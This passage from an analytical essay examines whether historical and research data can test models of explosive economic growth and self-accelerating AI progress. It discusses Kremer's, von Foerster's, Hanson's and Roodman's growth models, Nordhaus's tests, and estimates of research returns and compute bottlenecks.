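Without vintages, or dated copies of the data, analysts can easily mix versions. METR does this openly in its long-run trend, which combines revised time horizons for recent systems with the original values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It didn't re-estimate those three because its new software would have needed significant changes to run them. New results can change old values in Epoch AI's index, so an analyst would need to save the whole index on each date, along with the scores used to calculate it.

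Data vintages determine which data to use for fitting, but the analyst still has to choose which version of the outcome to score against. A forecaster who predicted a published number is fairly judged against that number under the rules in force when the forecast was made. On that basis, the AI 2025 respondents were right about FrontierMath. The best corrected estimate is more useful for judging whether a model describes AI progress correctly, and it would need its own error range.

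## Can models of explosive economic growth be tested on historical data?

Models of explosive economic growth depend on estimates of world population and output from before about 1800, which are far less certain than measurements of recent AI systems. But the quantities these models predict have a record thousands of years long. One model, published in 1960, predicted that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, a date that is now close.

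### Hyperbolic growth

An economy grows exponentially when its growth rate stays constant, and hyperbolically when the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If Y is output, t is time, and s and B are constants, then

dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

With B = 0, this is exponential growth at the rate s. With B above zero, the growth rate is sY^B, so a larger economy grows faster. Dividing both sides by Y^(1+B) and integrating from a starting output Y₀ gives

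Y^(−B) = Y₀^(−B) − Bst

The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t* = Y₀^(−B) ÷ (Bs). The left-hand side can reach zero only if Y becomes infinite. Written in terms of that date, the solution is

Y = [Bs(t* − t)]^(−1/B)

and the growth rate at any moment is 1 ÷ [B(t* − t)]. If B is 1, the economy grows at 1% a year a century before t* and at 10% a year a decade before it. The superexponential curve in AI 2027's timelines model has the same form, with B at about 0.15.

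Nobody expects infinite output. What historical data can test is whether the growth rate rises with size, and how fast.

### More people, more ideas

The best-known explanation for hyperbolic growth comes from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He assumed that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and that an invention costs the same however many people use it. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, and everyone benefits from all of them. If A is the level of technology, p is population and g is research productivity per person,

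growth rate of A = g × p

His other assumption comes from Malthus. Land is fixed, so extra people lower income per person, and population keeps rising until income falls back to subsistence. Better technology therefore leads to more people instead of richer ones. If land's share of output is 1 − α, population grows 1 ÷ (1 − α) times as fast as technology, so

growth rate of p = g × p ÷ (1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to population, which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. The result doesn't require every idea to be as easy to find as the last. Kremer showed that if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the population growth rate is proportional to about p^(2/3), and population still becomes infinite at a definite date.

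Kremer first tested the model by comparing the growth rate of world population with its size from one million BCE to 1990. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) cites two of Kremer's estimates of B, 1.03 and 1.22. In Kremer's table, population rose 3.8-fold between 1500 and 1900, and its growth rate rose 3.3-fold. The two no longer rose together between 1960 and 1980, when population grew by 47% but its growth rate fell from 2.0% to 1.8% a year.

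His other test compared regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years, such as the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Regions that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence for the mechanism than rising world population, which many theories could explain. But there are only a few such regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

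Kremer could explain the recent slowdown by adding the assumption that people have fewer children once they are rich enough. He added it when the slowdown was already in the data, so the improved fit isn't a test of the assumption.

### A forecast for November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. Their equation was

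population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The bracket reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026, which they called doomsday. They were partly joking. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster didn't really believe that the population would become infinite. The equation is still a precise forecast, made before the outcomes, that we can compare with more than sixty years of data. In the table, the recorded figures for 1960 and 1990 are Kremer's and the others are rounded United Nations estimates (all in billions):

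| Year | Equation | Recorded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | about 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 times too high |

For early October 2026, the equation gives about 1.7 trillion people. The real number is a little over 8 billion.

For a third of a century, the forecast looked accurate or even too low. The title of a 1987 article by Umpleby described world population as "Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* notes that it was ahead even in 1994. But the problem was visible earlier in growth rates. By the time of the 1987 article, population was growing more slowly than the equation required, and it was still ahead only because it had grown so fast before. The equation implies average growth of 1.6% a year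 in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s, while Kremer's figures give 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%.

The stated uncertainty didn't cover this failure. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave their date a margin of 5.5 years, but even the late end of that range, with the other constants unchanged, gives nearly 15 billion people for 2020. Like METR's interval for the doubling time, the margin didn't account for a change in the trend.

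They had also reported a kind of hindcast, writing that Charlemagne could have used the equation and the population estimates of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The hindcast compares each earlier forecast with the 1960 forecast rather than with an event, so it is not a rolling-origin test. It shows that the fitted date was becoming more stable, but not that the date was correct.

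Even the doomsday date was less certain than it looked. *End of the world in 2026?*, which includes an interactive version of the equation, notes that a date of 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

### A sequence of exponential modes

Economic output didn't slow down as much as population, because output per person kept rising. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled two million years of world output without a hyperbola. The simplest version adds several exponentials together:

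Y = c₁e^(g₁t) + c₂e^(g₂t) + c₃e^(g₃t)

The slowest-growing term starts out much larger than the others, so it dominates for a long time. A faster-growing term eventually overtakes it, and the growth rate of the whole economy then rises from g₁ towards g₂. Hanson identified the modes with hunting, farming and industry, each growing more than a hundred times faster than the one before.

Between transitions, this model predicts steady growth, and the sum never becomes infinite. It therefore fits recent decades more easily than a hyperbola does. The equation does not predict another mode. Hanson forecast one by extrapolating from the earlier transitions, and he suggested that its doubling time could be a matter of days. Two transitions are very little data for predicting the speed or date of a third.

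### Roodman's stochastic model

Roodman wanted to know whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions were real breaks or just random variation around a hyperbola. He added chance to the growth equation:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B))dW

The term δY allows for things wearing out or being forgotten, dW is a random shock at each instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Because output affects later growth, one early shock can change output for the next thousand years. An ordinary regression like Kremer's does not account for this. When Roodman tried both methods on simulated histories, the regression estimates of B varied nearly three times as much as the estimates from his method.

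His preferred data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. He chose the parameters that made each observation most probable given the one before. The estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date for infinite output was 2047. In the fitted model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but that figure doesn't account for the chance that the equation itself is wrong.

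He also varied the data:

| Data | B | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred series (one value a decade after 1950) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same with early output lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same with early output raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From one million BCE, one value a decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From one million BCE, yearly values after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
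| Another historian's output figures, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Errors in estimates of ancient output hardly change the forecast date, which depends much more on the most recent data. With data up to 2000, the median forecast was 2031, 31 years away. Extending the data to 2019 moved the median 16 years later, to 2047, which was 28 years away.

The reason is that growth did not speed up. A smooth hyperbola with B at 0.55 that becomes infinite in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. Roodman published the model in 2020, so the years since then are a real test. On the smooth curve, output would be 69% larger in 2026 than in 2019, while growth of 3% a year would make it 23% larger. The world economy has been much closer to the 3% path. A few slow years don't refute a model with random shocks,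 but they push back its median date for output becoming infinite.

### Checking each observation against the past

Roodman reports that actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE. This is limited support for the model, because he fitted it to the same record and the simulated histories vary enormously. In a sample of twenty, output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in one history and was still finite in 5000 CE in others. Falling near the middle of such a wide range doesn't show that the model predicts precisely.

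His more demanding check is a rolling-origin test with an expanding window, which he ran for each date from 1600 onwards. He recorded the percentile of each actual value among simulations of the next step. In a good model, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one to the next.

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its model's predictions from data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those predictions included early industrial growth. If the model were right, any given three consecutive observations would all be above the 90th percentile only once in a thousand times. The paper's fourteen observations contain twelve sets of three consecutive observations, so the chance that at least one set would be that high is at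 most about 1%. All four values since 1990 were low relative to the model's predictions.

Growth was therefore faster than the hyperbola predicts during the industrial revolution, and it has been slower in recent decades. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that his model can't fully account for it. The test is only pseudo-out-of-sample, but hindsight would normally help a model, so the failures are more convincing.

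### How much of the record is guesswork?

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argued that early population and output figures are too uncertain to establish the shape of growth over ten thousand years, and that a few separate phases may describe it as well as a single curve.

The figures for early periods come from a few sources. Kremer and Roodman took most of their population estimates before 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones admitted that their early figures were hypothetical but insisted that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates from different scholars rarely disagree by more than 30%, but that is partly because scholars copy and adjust each other's work. The economist Brad DeLong made this point about his own sources and wrote that similar estimates aren't necessarily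 correct.

Estimates of historical output also share sources. DeLong (1998) estimated world output back to one million BCE by combining Kremer's population series with estimates of income per person. Angus Maddison, whose work underlies most other long-run series, also relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023).

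Roodman set income per person at $400 a year, a subsistence level, for 10,000 BCE and earlier. Between Maddison's few early estimates, he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. It therefore falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer. Because of these assumptions, testing a model on output before 1500 mostly means testing it again on the same population estimates.

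Some published population figures contain plain mistakes. Roodman found that a 1984 paper put the population at some point in the distant past at 0.5 million, but multiplying the paper's stated area by its stated density gives 9.65 million. He wrote to the paper's author, who readily assumed that it contained an error.

The choice of estimates can also change how well a curve fits. Von Foerster and his colleagues reported a typical error of 7% against the figures they collected. But their equation gives 95 million people for the year 1, while Kremer's table has 170 million.

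### Phases or a single curve?

Kremer's population figures show why Garfinkel doubted a smooth acceleration. The growth rates below are averages over each period:

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BCE | 4 to 7 | 0.01% |
| 4000–2000 BCE | 7 to 27 | 0.07% |
| 2000 BCE–1 CE | 27 to 170 | 0.09% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
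| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% |
| 1750–1900 | 720 to 1,625 | 0.54% |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 to 3,019 | 1.03% |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019 to 5,333 | 1.90% |

Between 4000 BCE and 1500 CE, population rose 60-fold with little change in its growth rate. A typical population in 1000–1500 CE was about 25 times that of 4000–2000 BCE, so growth should have been about 25 times as fast if B was 1, or six times as fast with Roodman's 0.55. In the table it was only 1.4 times as fast. This looks more like one long farming phase followed by a rapid change after 1500 than steady acceleration.

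However, the phases depend on the same guesses. If 14 million people were alive in 4000 BCE instead of 7 million, growth over the next two thousand years was half as fast, and more of the later acceleration reappears. An error of that size is quite possible, since Roodman cites an uncertainty range of ±100% for population in 10,000 BCE and ±75% for the year 1.

In the forum discussion of his paper, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel wrote that if growth wasn't hyperbolic, he thought each era was most likely a mess with a rough upper limit on growth, rather than one of three clean exponentials. He also collected radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions, which Roodman called his favourite part of the paper.

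### Replies to Garfinkel

Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether it is above zero. Any positive value produces a date at which output becomes infinite, and a lower value only makes the acceleration gentler. This objection answers Garfinkel's criticism of Kremer's exact proportionality, but not the suggestion that growth was roughly constant within each era, which would put B near zero for thousands of years at a time.

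Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had no explicit statistical model. Any curve fits if the analyst can call every difference from the data an error, so the analyst must say how the errors should behave and then check that they do. If a curve is consistently too low for a century, its errors aren't random. Roodman pointed out that Kremer had checked this, while most writers on long-run growth had not. But Roodman's own check found non-random errors of this kind around the industrial revolution, and he accepted in his reply that growth may have accelerated in episodes. He added that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no more informative than verbal argument.

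Other participants disagreed about how much the hyperbola's simplicity should count in its favor. One commenter argued that because three exponentials need more parameters than one hyperbola, each particular combination of exponentials should start with a lower probability. Another found this only mildly persuasive, because concrete causes such as farming give independent reasons to expect breaks in the growth trend. Neither side calculated how much more probable the data were under one model than under the other. With so few reliable observations before 1700, the result would depend heavily on each model's assumptions about errors.

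A history of separate growth episodes doesn't rule out explosive growth either. Hanson's growth modes arrived at shrinking intervals, and Roodman noted that if this pattern continued, revolutions would come ever faster, with much the same result as hyperbolic growth. *A note on historical economic growth*, a reply on the blog Cold Takes, calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to past data and expresses little confidence in it.

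Standard economic forecasts have a similar weakness. Growth per person in the United States has averaged 1.7% a year since 1820. Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* contrasts standard extrapolations of about 3% a year or less for the world with Roodman's model, which gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043. Standard growth theory produces steady growth by assuming that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. When Roodman let output affect every input, steady growth almost never occurred. The long historical record is a reason not to assume that the growth pattern of the last two centuries will continue, though it can't show what will replace that pattern.

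### Nordhaus's tests

Instead of extending a curve, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that an acceleration had begun. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether cheaper computing could raise growth without limit. He concluded that this depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the σ in Roodman's equation). In the standard model,

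spending on information ÷ spending on other inputs = constant × (relative price of information)^(1−σ)

Suppose that the relative price of information falls by 20% a year. If σ is 1.5, businesses use so much more information that the spending ratio rises by about 12% a year, and information gradually comes to account for nearly all spending. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls by about 11% a year, and growth comes to depend on the inputs that remain expensive, even as information becomes almost free.

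An approaching singularity should show up in ordinary economic statistics. Information technology should account for a growing share of spending and investment, a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital rather than to workers, and productivity should grow faster each decade. Nordhaus tested these predictions, got mostly negative results, and concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share of income had been rising, as the theory predicts, but too slowly to suggest otherwise.

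These tests are better than fitting a hyperbola to ancient data because statistical offices publish the figures regularly and each test checks a step in the mechanism. But a rising capital share has other possible causes, such as weaker competition, so it wouldn't confirm the mechanism by itself. Nordhaus's data also end before businesses began using large language models, so his negative results describe the economic effects of earlier computers, and σ could rise if AI learned to do tasks that those computers could not.

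### What if AI replaces labour?

Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth, written for Open Philanthropy, offers an explanation for the long acceleration in growth and its recent end. For most of history, higher output led to more people, capital and technology, which together raised output further. Then birth rates fell as people became richer, so extra output no longer produced extra workers. Capital and technology alone weren't enough to keep growth accelerating. AI could restore the feedback loop if machines did the work of people, because an economy with more output can build more machines. A commenter on the essay *1960* similarly argued that AI systems can copy themselves, so population growth would no longer limit economic growth.

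A simple growth model shows the difference. Suppose that output depends on technology A, capital K and labour L:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

with a between 0 and 1. If L is fixed, each extra unit of capital adds less than the last, and growth fades unless technology keeps improving. If machines can do all the work, labour grows in proportion to capital. With suitable units, the equation becomes Y = A × K. When the economy invests a share i of its output, capital grows at the rate i × A, before allowing for wear. Diminishing returns to capital disappear, and every improvement in technology raises the growth rate permanently.

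Historical data, mainly from Kremer's separated regions, give some support to the idea that growth accelerates when output feeds back into all its inputs. But they include no period in which machines replaced labour in general, so they can't show whether or when AI will do so. The historical value of B also doesn't carry over to an economy of machines, because it reflects how quickly people had children and spread ideas. Factories might make new machine workers much faster, or they might run short of energy and materials. How much more research an AI workforce would produce depends on the returns to research effort, which have to be estimated separately.

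For the same reason, Roodman's median of 2047 isn't a forecast of AI progress. He used no data on AI, and the date depends on the assumption that the old feedback continued through decades when one of its main links no longer held. Its closeness to some forecasts of transformative AI isn't evidence for his date or for those forecasts.

The same history is compatible with collapse. In one simulation, Roodman let economic activity deplete natural resources that otherwise renewed slowly. The economy accelerated towards an explosion much as before, but then resources ran out and output fell to zero. Economic history before the peak would look similar whether explosion or collapse lay ahead, so we can't use a good fit to that history to predict which will follow.

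World output may not give much warning either. One participant in the discussion of Garfinkel's paper imagined an automated sector that doubles every one or two years. At 1% of the economy, it adds about half a percentage point to annual growth, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary good year. At 10%, it adds about five points. If the sector doubles every 18 months and the rest of the economy grows slowly, it goes from 1% to 10% in about five years.

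## Can past research data show whether AI progress would accelerate itself?

The feedback in takeoff models could make progress speed up or slow down, depending on the returns to research effort, meaning how much more a technology improves when more research goes into it. Economists have estimated these returns from past data for the whole US economy and for several kinds of software. Most of the software estimates are too uncertain to show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

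### The idea-production equation

Most takeoff models use a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means the efficiency of its algorithms. I is research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. λ describes how much extra effort helps at any one time. It is usually assumed to be below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some work. β, as in Kwa's model, describes how much harder progress becomes.

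While people do the research, I grows only if companies hire more of them. Once AI can do all of it, better software also increases I, because an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Research input is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. The equation is then the hyperbolic one that Roodman fitted to world output, with B equal to λ − β. If λ is smaller than β, growth continues but keeps slowing. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ/β, usually written r, exceeds one.

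Suppose that the first doubling of A takes 12 months:

| λ | β | r | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 42 months | 20 years |

The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference between them determines how quickly. With λ at 0.06 and β at 0.04, r is still 1.5, yet the tenth doubling takes 10.6 months and all ten take 9.4 years. Progress would accelerate so slowly that hardly anyone would notice.

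### Estimating the ratio

The simplest estimate assumes that technology has been growing at a constant rate. I^λ and A^β must then grow equally fast, which gives

r = growth rate of technology ÷ growth rate of research input

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known data. It found that research effort was rising across many industries while research productivity fell sharply. In its data for the US economy, technology grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 and research input by 5.15%, so r, the ratio of the two, is about 0.27. An economy with that ratio would slow down even if AI took over all its research.

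Falling research productivity doesn't always mean that r is below one, however. Bloom and colleagues' most famous example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Sustaining it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which is just over four doublings of research effort. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 20 times in four decades. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with almost five doublings of chip density, so r is nearly 5.

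Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared this shortcut with methods that add random shocks to Jones's equation. Where they had plenty of data, they chose the parameters that made the data most probable. Where they had little, they started from a very wide range of possible values and updated it using one measured improvement. Their results for r were:

| Field | Research input | Dividing growth rates | Model with shocks | 90% range |
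|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Researchers | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| Stockfish, a chess engine | Tests run per day | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic (SAT) solvers | Authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

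The first two ranges are approximate, calculated from standard errors, and the one for the US economy assumes that λ is positive.

Four of the five software ranges include 1. The exception is the range for SAT solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true, but their rate of progress is a rough guess. Erdil and colleagues based it on another paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and assumed that hardware efficiency had doubled every two years.

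For the chess engine Stockfish, the answer depends on the method. Its efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23% a year, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4, which implies acceleration. The fuller model, fitted to 255 measurements of the engine's strength, gives an r of 0.83, which implies a slowdown.

Erdil and colleagues also backtested the equation on Stockfish. They fitted it to the first 80% of the data, once with testing effort included and once with its effect set to zero. The remaining data were about 16 times as probable under the version that included testing as under the other. This is moderate evidence that research input matters, but they deliberately chose the split so that the fitted part included Stockfish's sudden jump in 2020, when it adopted a neural network. In the US data, they couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on technology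 (p = 0.13).

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. The ranges in the table are consistent with that possibility, but also with diminishing returns outweighing the feedback.

### Why more years of data may not help

Research inputs and technology have mostly grown together, so their effects are hard to separate. In Bloom and colleagues' US data, the correlation between the two is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 years of data equivalent to only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The ratio r is easier to estimate, but the speed of any acceleration depends on λ − β, so we could know r precisely and still know little about how fast a takeoff would be.

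The research input is also uncertain. For computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months while the number of authors nearly doubled every year. But researchers also had much more computing power for their experiments, which may have produced some of the progress. If the combined input had tripled every year, r would be 0.84 instead of the 1.45 found by counting only authors.

Progress may also increase research effort, since researchers and money tend to move into fields that already look promising. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes research effort without affecting progress in any other way. Erdil and colleagues couldn't find a convincing example for Stockfish.

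Measures of progress are as poorly defined as measures of input. Software efficiency depends on the problem and its size, so a single number averages gains that can differ widely. Economists measure technological progress across the whole economy as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital, and the result depends on how they measure education or output.

### Can research continue without more compute?

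Running more AI researchers helps only if they can make progress without a matching increase in compute for experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that labour and experimental compute start out equally important, and compute then stays fixed. Research effort rises as follows:

| σ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
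|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 times | 30 times | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out the conditions under which AI that can fully replace human researchers would cause explosive growth. If σ is above one, r only has to exceed one. If σ is exactly one, r multiplied by labour's share of the inputs must exceed one, so with a share of one half, r must be above two. If σ is below one, β must be negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier. They consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

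Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from what AI companies had bought. The price of compute has fallen sharply relative to researchers' wages, and a company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they got a σ of 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

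Whitfill and Wu then measured the compute input as the number of experiments close to the size of the largest model. Such experiments need more compute as AI models grow, so a fixed amount of compute allows fewer of them. This one change lowered their estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments produces no extra progress.

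In Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks, the estimates based on large experiments stayed between −0.77 and 0.13. The estimates based on raw compute varied more. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently gave 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is below one and the main estimate from raw compute, 2.58, is above it, so the two imply opposite answers about an explosion.

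There are reasons to prefer either version. The data on raw compute are better, but controlling for the size of training runs changed the estimate completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. The answer could also change if AI became better than people at predicting from small experiments what will work in large models, because a shortage of large experiments would then matter less.

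The data can't settle the question because Whitfill and Wu had almost no direct information on research compute. They assumed that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not bias Whitfill and Wu's two estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but it would if the ratio changed over time. Their assumption also holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run, although they wanted to measure the effect of that number.

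Cunningham and colleagues cite separate evidence that algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that is right, some past progress in algorithms may have depended on training runs getting larger, and such progress would slow if the runs stopped growing.

More detailed theory doesn't remove this uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI that gets more research out of each chip and AI that can do more tasks that previously only people could do. But its model omits shortages of compute for training and experiments by design, so its conditions for an intelligence explosion apply only if neither shortage limits research.

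### How strong is the feedback now?

AI doesn't yet do all AI research, so r alone can't tell us how strong the feedback is today. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

returns to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of ln A

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, and ln A is the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. If the product exceeds one, progress can accelerate without any growth in staff or compute. If AI did all the research and its output were proportional to A, the last two quantities would multiply to one, so the condition would be that r exceeds one.

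They estimate the returns to research by dividing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, as have staff and experimental compute, so the ratio is one. They derive the third quantity from the relationship between training compute and index scores, which gives about 6.5 points for each unit of ln A. The feedback is therefore strong enough if one more index point raises research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

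They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 4^(1/16) is 1.09. With this estimate, the product of the three quantities is a little under 0.6, well below one.

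Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, partly because engineers reported it themselves. It also describes engineering work, which AI speeds up more than research as a whole. The engineers were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16 points may not match the gain they reported. If the true figure were twofold, the gain would be only 4% per point.

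Other plausible changes push the result the other way. An average over 16 points may hide a recent increase, as Cunningham and colleagues suspect. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. The table keeps the growth of research inputs at threefold a year:

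| Algorithmic progress per year | Returns to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale gave the sixfold rate, and Cunningham and colleagues list a tenfold estimate among their sources. At that rate, the same 9% would be enough for acceleration. But research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research input now grew as fast as algorithms improve, the returns would again equal one.

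Dividing growth rates overestimated Stockfish's returns almost threefold. The method also relies on steady growth, which would end if AI began to accelerate its own development. The calculation suggests that the feedback was too weak over the past two years for AI progress to accelerate itself, but the estimate is so uncertain that the feedback could already be strong enough.

In a note on the paper, published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

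Even if the product is above one, it might not stay there, in which case progress would accelerate for a while and then slow. AI may quickly find the easy improvements and then run out of them. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares this possibility to a robot that picks only low-hanging fruit. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program runs at half of a chip's potential speed, perfecting it can only double its speed. And if AI improves one of two processes that each use half the compute, total efficiency can at most double until AI learns to improve the other.

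Cunningham and colleagues also assume that AI and human effort improve algorithms in the same way, which lets them use data on human effort to predict the effect of AI. As with Kwa's model, AI has so far done too little research for anyone to test this assumption.

### Measurements that would narrow the estimates

The gain per index point is the largest unknown in the present-day calculation. A company could measure it by randomly giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing how much each team improves its algorithms. This would replace a survey of how productive engineers feel with a measurement of results.

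Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the last of these. Together with the training compute of models released since 2024, these figures would show whether the returns to research are closer to one or two.

Experiments are needed to settle the dispute about compute, as Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI have argued. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning different amounts of labour and experimental compute to research teams. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling labour does little to distinguish low values of σ from high ones. In the example with equally important inputs, it raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and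 a survey or small trial could easily miss that difference.

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates would differ clearly for a hundredfold increase in researchers, with one implying a 2-fold gain and the other a 30-fold gain. No company can hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents while keeping the compute for experiments fixed. Repeating the trial as the largest models grow would also show whether the same experimental compute yields less progress each time, which is the assumption on which the two estimates differ.

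## Why does near-term evidence separate rival long-range models so poorly?

Models that place the same event decades apart often predict nearly the same next few years. An observation can favour one model over another only if the two gave it different probabilities. The likelihood ratio measures that difference:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation under model A ÷ its probability under model B

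To update, a reader multiplies the odds they gave A over B by this ratio.

### What a year without AGI is worth

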